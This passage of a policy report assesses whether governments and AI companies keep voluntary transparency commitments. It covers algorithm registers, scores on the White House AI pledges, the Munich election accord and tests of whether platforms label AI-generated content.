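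Nobody knows how many tools should be on the register, so the eightfold increase does not show how complete it is. Departments were also adopting more AI over those years, so the number of records would probably have grown anyway. The order did not work quickly. Bello y Villarino and colleagues cite Guardian reporting from late 2024, months after the scheme became mandatory, that many departments had failed to list their AI. They saw a slight improvement in 2025, but many high-risk systems that campaigners had identified were still missing. Each department decides for itself when a change to a tool is big enough to need an updated record.

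A British record also takes more effort than an Australian statement. Departments have to write one for each tool, with a short summary and a longer account of how the tool works and what effects it has. An Australian agency can meet its duty with one page that names no system. Given the extra work, it's not surprising that the British scheme's coverage looks worse.

The Dutch national algorithm register is voluntary. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on it, including a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Some small towns may have little to register, so the first figure may overstate neglect. Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the form helped by making officials ask whether a system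 was justified and what its legal basis was. But watchdogs and oversight bodies found the published information of limited use.

According to Bello y Villarino and colleagues, American federal agencies must assess their AI systems and list them publicly, and must stop using any system they don't assess and list. Losing a working system would disrupt an agency far more than writing an entry would, and neither the Australian nor the British rule has a comparable consequence.

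China enforces registration most strictly, though its register covers companies and not government agencies. A company that fails to register a public-facing AI service can face fines or a forced shutdown, and some app stores refuse to list services without a registration number. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms from 3,787 organizations by November 2025. But strong sanctions can fill a register that still gives the public little information. Chinese officials collect detailed safety assessments, while the public sees only a few basic facts about each algorithm, in Word files that can't be searched together.

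### Compulsion, central lists and outside attention

The best evidence on compulsion comes from Australia, where the same policy bound some bodies and only encouraged others. Of the 208 bodies on Weatherall and colleagues' final list, 100 had no statement, and another 23 had published one although they were not on the DTA's list. Bound bodies published much more often under either count of who was bound. If the DTA is right, all of the bound bodies published and roughly 19% of the unbound ones did. If the 30 disputed bodies were also bound, the figures are about 75% and 25%.

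Some of the difference in publication between bound and unbound agencies has nothing to do with compulsion. The unbound group includes courts and intelligence bodies, which have their own reasons not to publish, and small offices that a parent department's statement may cover. Bound agencies also had a deadline and an office that expected an email when they published. The evidence can't show how much each of these factors contributed. New Zealand's signatories had none of them, so comparing the two countries doesn't separate their effects either.

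Mandatory rules did not ensure that agencies acted on time, as a later Australian rule also shows. A Department of Finance briefing describes Chief AI Officers as mandatory for all non-corporate Commonwealth entities by July 2026, and Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the Chief AI Officer deadline* reports that some agencies failed to appoint one in time. An agency could give the title to its existing accountable official, so complying took little work.

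On 31 March 2026, long after most of the statements had gone online, DTA (2026) announced a central public register with links to every statement. It reported that all 94 bound agencies had published one, along with 20 volunteers. The register can't have prompted the statements that were already online, but it made them much easier to find. Before that, very few agencies had followed the DTA's advice to link to the statement from their site's main menu.

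A public list of the agencies bound by the rules also lets outsiders dispute who belongs on it. The mandatory section of the DTA's *Australian Government AI transparency statements* includes the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which was missing from the list of 92 that the researchers received in November. It also includes the Net Zero Economy Authority, apparently the body listed under an earlier name among the 30 without statements. The DTA had evidently changed its view of who was bound or corrected an oversight. The DTA does not check what the statements contain, so an agency that publishes a page of borrowed text gets the same entry as one that publishes a detailed account.

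Outside attention probably had more effect on the DTA than on the agencies. The researchers had found 101 statements before they published anything, so their work can't have prompted those. Press coverage of the missed deadline might have prompted a few, since it began within days. The DTA contacted the researchers only after the October article, and launched the register five months later, a month after the full study recommended one. Its announcement does not mention the research, and the DTA may already have had a register in mind.

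The standard has also changed, and DTA now requires agencies to answer separately whether the public may interact with their AI and whether it may significantly affect the public. Weatherall and colleagues had asked for that split and for a separate question about decisions made without human intervention, which the new standard does not have. An agency can no longer answer with the Treasury's sentence, but it can still leave unclear whether a human checks the result.

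In Britain, the compulsory order and the press criticism came within a year of each other, and the number of records grew after both. Comparing each department's dated records with a list of the tools it was using would help to show which of the two caused the increase. The register includes publication dates, but nobody has published the lists of tools.

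## The White House commitments, scored item by item

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments that AI companies made there in 2023, whereas Australia's technology agency at least kept a list of which agencies had published a statement. Outsiders had to check the companies' progress instead. Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check, scoring all 16 signatories on every part of the commitments. The companies earned 53% of the available points on average, and cost explains only part of what they left undone.

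### How the researchers scored the companies

The White House text doesn't define when a company has done enough, so the researchers turned its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws became two indicators, and the commitment to publish reports became seven. They also wrote criteria for each indicator and revised them as disagreements came up. For example, to earn the point for empowering "trust and safety" teams, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.

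To gather evidence, they first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, usage policies, blog posts and model cards (which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests). They then ran a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search service, about what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, read the pages it returned, and sorted all the evidence by company and indicator. They counted only what the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score, but it also means that a company can gain points by writing more about what it already does.

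The two researchers who scored the companies each had to give a source and a quotation for every score. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, almost a quarter, and the whole team then discussed and settled those. The researchers published a reason for every score, so anyone can rework the results under different rules.

Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't quite match the scope of the pledge. When Microsoft signed in July 2023, the text covered only models more powerful overall than the best then on the market, which included GPT-4. The researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, which may well fall outside that scope. Microsoft lost a point for a missing safety test that the pledge may not have required.

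### Results by company

The table shows each company's score in the released data. The researchers gave companies points by default for items that did not apply to them, such as watermarks for a company whose flagship model makes no images or audio. The last column leaves those items out. "Forum member" means the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for developers of the most capable models.

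| Company | Signed | Forum member | Score | Score without items that do not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% | 77% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 67% | 66% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% | 46% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50% | 42% |
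| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% | 42% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 47% | 30% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% | 35% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40% | 31% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 37% | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% | 27% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% | 13% |

Without the default points, the mean falls from 53% to 49%. Palantir loses the most, because half of its 14 points were for items that did not apply to it. Apple came last, but it had only five months between signing and the cut-off, while the others had at least 15.

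Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Forum members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. These comparisons are nearly the same because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored below the September average. This is only one company, but it suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large developer with staff for this kind of work. Wang and colleagues also doubt that two extra months made much difference, and suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

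Forum membership also earned points directly. The researchers credited every member with sharing information with other companies and with belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without these two indicators, members score 73% and non-members 42%, so the points account for only a small part of the gap.

### Sorting the items by cost

The researchers grouped their indicators by commitment, not by how much they cost to deliver. The next table sorts the items by cost where that is reasonably easy to judge. The counts come from the released scores, while the costs and motives are estimates. Palantir is missing from the last row because it does not develop frontier models.

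| Promise | Likely cost | Company's own reason to do it | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Low | Attracts customers | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | Low | Gives a say in the standards | 16 of 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | Low | Limits liability | 15 of 16 |
| Report appropriate uses | Low | Guides customers | 12 of 16 |
| Report limitations | Low | Weak | 12 of 16 |
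| Reward reports of flaws in AI systems | Low for a large firm | Finds faults early | 8 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Low on a loose reading | Good publicity | 0 of 16 |
| Report on societal risks such as bias | Higher | Weak | 7 of 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | Higher | Weak | 5 of 16 |
| Report results of adversarial tests | Higher | None, since it exposes failures | 5 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | Higher | Builds goodwill | 2 of 16 |
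| Red-team models (three indicators) | Higher | Prevents embarrassment | 17 of 48 |
| Protect model weights (three indicators) | Higher | Protects trade secrets | 8 of 45 |

The companies earned about 71% of the points for the low-cost items and about 28% for the others. Cost clearly matters, but it can't be the only explanation, because the low-cost items ranged from ones that every company met to ones that none did.

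The table omits watermarking, which many companies passed by default, and promises such as "advancing privacy", whose cost varies widely with how much a company chooses to do.

Joining a forum was the easiest of these promises to keep. All 16 companies earned the point through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had set up. But only seven belonged to a forum that, in the researchers' judgment, shared sensitive information about risks. Six were members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the seventh was Stability AI, which had committed to sharing information about child sexual abuse material. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release.

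Even the seven points for sharing information about risks reflect membership or promises more than actual exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the forum, starting with other frontier developers. Even then, nobody outside the exchanges could see what the companies share.

Reporting limitations and appropriate uses should also have been easy, but OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the points for either, though a few paragraphs would have been enough. Its report on o1 covered several safety problems, but the researchers did not consider this a comprehensive account of the model's limitations. Its usage policies listed only what customers must not do.

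The researchers graded some other companies more leniently. Cohere earned the limitations point by listing the languages its model supported, and Google earned it with a short section at the end of its Gemini report. So OpenAI scored zero on limitations partly because it was graded more strictly and partly because its documents had a gap.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty program, a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products and report them privately. Large technology firms have run such programs for ordinary software for years, so extending them to AI systems mostly means rewriting the rules and finding staff who can judge the new reports. The payments are small for a company the size of Apple or IBM. Even so, the companies averaged 34% on this commitment, and eight scored zero.

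The 34% score is too low. In both the July text and the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for AI systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Doing either would keep the promise, but Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that did only one scored 50%. Google lost a point because it extended its existing program to attacks on generative AI instead of starting a new one, and Inflection lost a point because it started a new program but had no older one to extend.

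Judged by the pledge's own wording, eight of the 16 companies delivered: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That 50% rate is still low for a commitment so easy to meet.

OpenAI's place on that list is open to dispute. The researchers credited it with expanding its bounty to problems with its models. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a separate check one year after the first signing, reported that OpenAI's program excluded issues with its models. If that was still true at the end of 2024, OpenAI had a bounty for its software but not the one it promised, and the count falls to seven.

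The eight companies with zeros were not all starting from nothing. At least four already ran some kind of bounty program:

- Apple had extended its program to the computing system that runs its AI in the cloud, but not to the AI itself.
- Salesforce promoted a bounty as a defense against AI-powered attacks without specifying that its own AI systems were covered.
- Palantir's bounties did not mention AI.
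- Cohere had an invitation-only program but published too little about it for the researchers to judge what it did.

Palantir and Salesforce might have earned the point by adding one sentence, provided that they were willing to act on the reports. Researchers who find a flaw also need that sentence. Piao (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and treated silence about AI flaws as its own category, because silence leaves researchers unsure whether a report is welcome.

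A company might hesitate to offer a bounty for ways around a chatbot's safeguards. These are much easier to find than ways to break into a server, so the bounty could bring in too many reports, many describing problems that nobody knows how to fix. Anthropic dealt with this by inviting selected researchers to its program for model safety issues. Inflection's program was also closed to the general public. A small trial of this kind would have satisfied the pledge, so the risk of too many reports is a weak reason for doing nothing, though it is a good reason to start small.

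The low scores surprised Wang and colleagues, since a company that wants people to use its bounty has good reason to advertise it. They connect the result to earlier research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that unclear company policies can discourage outsiders from testing AI systems for fear of legal action. A company would spend little money by promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it would give up some control over who examines its products.

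### Cost, commercial interest and vague wording

The scores for public reports are the best evidence that cost is not the main problem. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described adversarial testing but did not report the results, which the pledge calls for. They had already paid for the testing, which was the expensive part. Publishing the results would have taken a few more pages, but it might have shown customers, journalists and lawyers where the models failed.

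Companies may also have a safety reason for holding back, because a detailed account of a successful attack can help someone repeat it. But they can report how often their defenses failed without describing the attacks, and Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all published enough to earn the point.

Commercial interest explains these results better than cost. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is part of selling them. All but Apple listed inappropriate uses, which gives a company grounds for blocking a customer and helps it avoid blame. The companies were much less likely to publish information that might count against a product, even when they had it ready.

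Scores for protecting model weights were very low, even though a company that spends heavily on training a model has a strong interest in keeping the weights from thieves. The most likely explanation is that companies protect their weights but say little about it, because describing their security benefits them much less than the security itself and might help an attacker. If so, commercial interest predicts what companies publish better than it predicts what they do.

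Vague wording also affects the scores, mostly because it leaves so much to the scorer's judgment. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is among the easiest promises to keep if read loosely, though several had done something close to it. Microsoft hosted a series with the comedian Trevor Noah about AI and global problems, but the researchers rejected it as a one-off. They also rejected a $2 million fund that Microsoft and OpenAI started for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, because the companies' description of the fund covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations and impact.

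To earn the point, a company needed a sustained program covering all four subjects named in the pledge. That reading is defensible, but the pledge does not require every initiative to cover all four or to last for a set time. A more generous scorer could have given Microsoft and OpenAI the point for the fund. The score of zero means that no company had a full public education program, not that all 16 ignored the promise.

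Elsewhere, vague wording helped the companies. The researchers considered the commitment on societal risks, which includes promises to advance privacy and protect children, the vaguest of all. The companies still averaged 55% on it, slightly above their overall mean. The researchers gave credit on this commitment for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

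The same problem affected items that look clear. Five companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had also published safety evaluations, but the researchers did not give them the point because the tests did not cover severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The pledge mentions dangerous capabilities as an example of what to include, and only as far as a company can responsibly disclose the results. Counting any published safety evaluation would double the number of companies earning the point from five to ten.

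Some companies also earned points for doing fairly little. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one shared event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce had run two external exercises of its own and IBM had hired an outside company, but neither scored because they gave too little detail about how the testing worked. Taking part in one shared event does not seem to be better evidence of a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing program than what Salesforce and IBM did.

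Commercial interest therefore explains most of the differences in scores among the cheap items. The cheap items did better overall because of their lower cost, and several totals could have come out quite differently because the items were vaguely worded. These interpretations rest on only 16 companies, and the three causes overlap, since a company with little to gain from an item will probably also interpret it as loosely as possible.

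### When a zero means silence

A company could fulfill the seven commitments other than public reporting without telling anyone. Of the 224 zeros in the released data, 184 (82%) fall under those seven.

The 40 scores of zero for public reporting are the strongest evidence of broken promises, setting aside disputes over how much detail was enough. The average score for this commitment was 64%.

Some of the other 184 zeros are also fairly informative, because a public bounty or a course for workers has to be visible to work. Others reveal almost nothing about whether the company delivered. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and still scored zero for internal red-teaming, because the researchers could not tell whether the exercises covered the required risks. Meta said it intended to watch for insider threats but gave no evidence that it had begun, and it also scored zero.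 The same score may therefore cover a company that fully delivered and one that had not started.

Wang and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that the companies made these promises in public and had often spoken in favor of transparency. That is a good reason to expect more disclosure but a weaker reason to count silence as failure. The 53% is best read as the share of promises for which the public could find adequate evidence. The share the companies actually kept might be much higher, or lower if some of the documents overstate what the companies did.

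Half of the companies received full marks for watermarking by default. Without them, the average falls from 92% to about 84%, which is still the highest for any commitment. The researchers based this score on company documents, and it does not measure whether the labels work in practice.

The study gives two different averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. Wang and colleagues' published conference version has the same discrepancy.

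The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers decided was not a frontier developer and gave all three points by default. Those points raise the companies' total from 8 of 48 (17%) to 11 of 48 (22.9%). The released scores match the 22.9%. But the researchers also write that 11 companies, including Palantir, scored zero and that no company received full marks. Both statements fit only the 17%.

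Both figures are skewed by Palantir, which has no weights to protect but gets credit in the first and loses it in the second. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45, or 18%, which is the fairest summary for the companies to which the promise applied. Even that is probably a little low, since Meta and Stability AI release the weights of their main models for anyone to download. The pledge covers only proprietary, unreleased weights, so it applies to those models only before release.

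Palantir's default points also explain why its overall score is 37% in the study's text but 47% in the released data. Scale AI's score differs less, at 37% in the text and 40% in the data. The data include a point for Scale AI sharing information with other companies, but the written justification does not. Neither error changes the overall picture, and the published mean of 53.3% matches the released data. The abstract of the conference version rounds the mean to 54%, which is slightly too high.

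### Checks before and since

In the best-known earlier inquiry, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories in July 2024, a year after they signed, what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found that the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding reports from outsiders and publishing reports of their own. The later scores broadly agree, except that the companies did fairly well on public reporting when the researchers counted easy items such as describing capabilities.

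Merve Hickok, a lecturer who commented on the anniversary for the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices in the companies' own products but thought they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. Heikkilä relied mainly on what the companies chose to tell her, so her inquiry could show which promises they were keen to discuss, but not what share they had kept.

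In December 2024, just before Wang and colleagues' cut-off, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, also wrote to signatories. The correspondence it released (Brennan Center for Justice, 2025) includes a request to Amazon for a statement on its progress toward both the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections. Asking companies directly can reveal unpublished work that a search of their websites would miss. But a company's press office has every reason to describe that work generously, so its reply still needs supporting evidence.

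Nobody appears to have scored the White House commitments again with evidence from after 2024. The closest substitute is the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, gave nine companies in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, and protection against existential risks was the weakest area across the industry. But the indicators are the institute's own, and at least four of the nine companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, never signed the White House commitments. The grades therefore can't show whether the 16 signatories have become better at keeping their 2023 promises.

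Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute's reviewers could supplement public documents with a survey of the companies. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, another task that takes little effort. None of the four that did not respond had signed the White House pledge.

Anyone rescoring the companies would also have to recheck some of the easiest points. All 16 forum points and both points for sharing information with the government depended on the US AI Safety Institute or its consortium. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is due to review AI models, so OpenAI and Anthropic may still qualify for the government point, and other companies may now qualify too. For the forum point, a scorer would need to check whether the consortium still meets and which of the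 16 companies still take part.

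## Corporate AI principles and industry accords

Wang and colleagues could compare companies on the White House commitments because all 16 had signed nearly the same text. Corporate AI principles are harder to audit because each company writes its own, and most of what they list is values rather than specific actions. Companies that join an industry accord do agree to a shared text, but it may not specify how to check whether they kept their commitments.

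### One company's principles, sentence by sentence

In January 2025 Amazon answered the Brennan Center's request for a statement on its voluntary commitments. The reply (Schrantz, 2025) describes the company's approach to responsible AI in 20 sentences. The table paraphrases each sentence and marks whether it can be checked.

| No. | Sentence, in brief | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsible AI has eight dimensions, including fairness and safety | No |
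| 2 | Security is a priority throughout the company | No |
| 3 | Amazon's models have "best-in-class security" | No |
| 4 | Customers can connect to a model without exposing traffic to the internet | Yes |
| 5 | Amazon always encrypts customer data, and customers can use their own keys | Only the part about keys |
| 6 | Its cloud business was the first major provider to announce a certain AI certification | Yes |
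| 7 | Amazon agreed to voluntary AI commitments | Yes |
| 8 | It keeps investing in safety in line with them | No |
| 9 | Its red-teaming is "state-of-the-art" | No |
| 10 | It tested its Nova models extensively in-house | No |
| 11 | It developed testing methods with other, unnamed companies | No |
| 12 | It gives researchers incentives to test its systems | Yes |
| 13 | It encourages reports of security flaws, including in AI | Yes |
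| 14 | It works through outside organizations on best practice | No |
| 15 | It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | Yes |
| 16 | It takes part in the Partnership on AI | Yes |
| 17 | It took part in a federal cybersecurity agency's AI initiative | Yes |
| 18 | It is a leader in technology for disclosing synthetic media | No |
| 19 | The Nova models include an image model and a video model | Yes |
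| 20 | It watermarks the images and video they make, and adds metadata to the images | Yes |

Ten sentences are checkable, nine are not, and one is partly checkable, though some of these verdicts are debatable. The checkable sentences describe products, memberships and current or past practices, and none commits Amazon to doing something new by a specific date.

Only the values apply to future products, and nobody can check whether Amazon follows them. Four of the eight dimensions (fairness, explainability, controllability, and "veracity and robustness") are not mentioned again after the first sentence. To audit Amazon on fairness, an outsider would have to decide what fairness requires and for which product, and Amazon could reasonably disagree.

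Amazon's policy goes beyond one email and includes more specific rules elsewhere. Broad values are useful because they cover products that don't exist yet, and a company could keep its values broad while attaching one task with a deadline to each.

### Counting principles and practices across many companies

Since principles rarely name acts, researchers who study many companies often start by counting whether the principles exist. The World Benchmarking Alliance does this for 200 large technology companies. It found a public set of AI principles at 33 of them in 2021, 52 in September 2023 and 71 in September 2024, as it reported in *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The latest count from the World Benchmarking Alliance is 77. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 the year before. (Nine newcomers should have brought the total to 80, so a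 few companies probably dropped out of the count or the sample.)

Far fewer companies (24) explained how they govern AI internally, and none showed that it had comprehensively assessed the effects of its AI systems on human rights.

Publishing AI principles takes little effort, and companies often do it when asked. From September 2022, an investor coalition brought together by the World Benchmarking Alliance pressed 44 companies to publish theirs, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. The alliance had no comparison group, and many companies were probably writing AI policies anyway in the months after ChatGPT appeared. But some companies acknowledged that the investors had prompted or sped up their decision, which is better evidence than the timing alone. The coalition has since started asking how companies apply their principles, and it still finds large gaps in what they disclose.

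Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers favored large companies and sectors where AI poses more risk to workers, so the sample is not random. They used a language model to fill in a survey from each company's public documents, but only where the evidence was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their answers.

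About 44% of the companies publicly described an AI strategy, and 40% reported oversight of AI by their board or a committee. But only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal registry of their AI models. A registry is the corporate version of the algorithm lists that New Zealand's agencies were slow to publish. Companies keep registries mainly for their own use, though, so the figure may be low mainly because companies don't report the registries they have.

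Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO mostly put the share of companies that adhere to an AI governance framework at 13%, but in one place they put it at 28.7%. The 13% figure is almost certainly right, because it fits their statement that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework, and 28.7% appears elsewhere as the answer to a different question. More than half of the companies that do name a framework cite the EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than a voluntary standard.

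A third study relies on companies' self-reports. Fifth Quadrant, a research firm, published the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* in September 2024 with sponsorship from the government's National AI Centre. Western Independent (2024) reported that 78% of businesses agreed with the researchers' statements about responsible AI, while 29% had put the practices into effect.

The 78% therefore measures agreement rather than awareness. A separate question measured awareness, and two thirds of organizations knew of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024). Agreeing that AI should be fair requires no action, so it's not surprising that most businesses agreed.

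| Sample | Evidence | Broad statement | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 large technology companies, 2025 | Public documents | Has public AI principles: 38% | Explains how it governs AI internally: 12% |
| 2,972 companies worldwide, 2025 | Public documents and company replies | Describes an AI strategy: 44% | Has a policy on human oversight: 12% |
| Australian businesses, 2024 | Survey answers | Agrees with statements on responsible AI: 78% | Has put the practices into effect: 29% |

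In all three studies, broad statements are about three times as common as practices. The first two studies miss anything a company does without publishing it, so their figures for practices are likely too low. The Australian figure for practices is likely too high, because nobody checked the answers and businesses have reason to exaggerate.

Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, told Western Independent that businesses hadn't had enough exposure to the practical steps. That may be true of technical work such as testing for bias, but it is less convincing for the least-adopted practices, which included discussing responsible AI with business leaders (25%) and reviewing global best practice (24%). These take a meeting and some reading, so low priority seems a likelier explanation than difficulty, as with New Zealand's missing contact points.

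### The Munich accord on elections

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Six more had joined within three months, according to CyberScoop, and the total eventually reached 27. The signatories include large developers, social media platforms, security firms, a chip designer and small companies that specialize in detecting fakes.

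The signatories made eight promises but agreed on no measures of progress and no outside audit. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed what they reported on three occasions:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories, and 85% replied. That is 22 of 26, since Warner's office never contacted the advertising technology firm Zefr.
- In September 2024 the accord's website published progress updates. The Brennan Center puts participation at less than half, although its own score sheets show updates from 14 of the 27, counting LinkedIn and GitHub separately from their owner, Microsoft.
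- In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked all 27 for a statement, and 12 responded.

Few items take less effort than replying. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the Brennan Center the same day by pointing to an update it had already written. Google also pointed to its existing update. Amazon took almost six weeks and blamed staff absences. Some of the companies that didn't reply, such as Meta and Adobe, had reported on both earlier occasions and may have felt they had nothing to add. NetApp, a data storage company, reported nothing on any of the three occasions.

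The researchers rated each company on each promise and kept its best rating from the three occasions. The next table adds up the ratings in the Brennan Center's published score sheets (2025).

| Promise | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to identify AI content | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess own models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
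| Detect deceptive content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Respond to it, for example with labels | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Work with other companies | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Be transparent to the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Engage with civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Educate the public | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

The companies fully met 38% of the promises that applied to them, partly met 30%, and failed to meet or report on 32%. Only Google and OpenAI met all eight.

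Transparency had the lowest rate of full delivery, at six of 23 companies. The researchers wanted more than a policy on deceptive election content, which would fit on a page and should have been among the easiest items to deliver. They marked ElevenLabs down for not publishing information about the content it had removed, which takes more work and could embarrass the company. More companies ignored public education than any other promise, though a short guide for voters would have partly met it.

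In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center based its ratings entirely on the companies' own accounts, which it assumed were made in good faith and did not verify. Companies that had sent no report received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings. Like the White House scores, these ratings therefore show which companies reported more reliably than they show which ones acted.

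The researchers also differed from Wang and colleagues in how they scored items that barely applied to a company. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks by default for watermarking under the White House commitments. The researchers rated the accord's similar promise only "partly met" because Anthropic had not described any tool for identifying where content came from.

The accord's title limits it to the 2024 elections. In June 2026 Verified Voting (2026), an American group concerned with election technology, posted an open letter asking companies to commit to the accord for future elections. The letter also called for regular transparency reports, which would fill the biggest gap in the original.

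### Testing whether platforms label AI content

Labeling is one of the few areas where outsiders can test what a company does without relying on the company's own reports. They can post an AI-generated image or video and see whether a label appears.

Metadata, watermarks and labels are easy to confuse. Metadata is information attached to a file. The best-known version, Content Credentials, records how someone made the file and which tools they used. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), oversees that standard. A watermark is a signal in the image or sound itself, often invisible. A label is the notice that a viewer sees.

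For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to open.

The test used only one video, and not every platform had promised to label it. TikTok and LinkedIn clearly fell short, because they had said they would use the Content Credentials standard to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised to do so only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard.

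Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test that October. Its reporters published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labeled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos.

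In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The next table compares its results with the Brennan Center's ratings for the accord's promise on technology to identify AI content.

| Platform | Company's rating under the accord | Share of AI content labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Met | 67% |
| Pinterest | Did not sign | 67% |
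| YouTube (Google) | Met | About 50% |
| TikTok | Met | About 33% |
| Instagram (Meta) | Met | 14% |

All four signatories have the same rating, but their results range from 14% to 67%, and a company that never signed tied for first place. A "met" rating is therefore weak evidence of what users see, and so are the White House signatories' high scores for watermarking. The low results don't prove that any company broke the accord, which covered election content in 2024 and mostly required companies to develop and support the technology.

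### How a member of the standard can fail

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on the coalition's steering committee, and TikTok is an ordinary member. Membership gives a company a say in the standard, but a label appears only if several separate steps work:

1. The AI tool attaches metadata to the file.
2. The metadata survives until the file reaches the platform.
3. The platform reads that kind of metadata.
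4. The platform shows a label to the viewer.

If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of AI content would end up with a label.

The tests found problems at several of these steps. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own AI tool, according to Indicator. It used older metadata from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC reports that Instagram recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest read OpenAI's Content Credentials but missed Google's, although both companies use the same standard. Andy Parsons, who works on the standard at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal use without showing users anything.

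These are real technical problems, but companies that help run the standard are well placed to fix them. Google and Meta have the least excuse when they miss content from their own tools, because they control every step.

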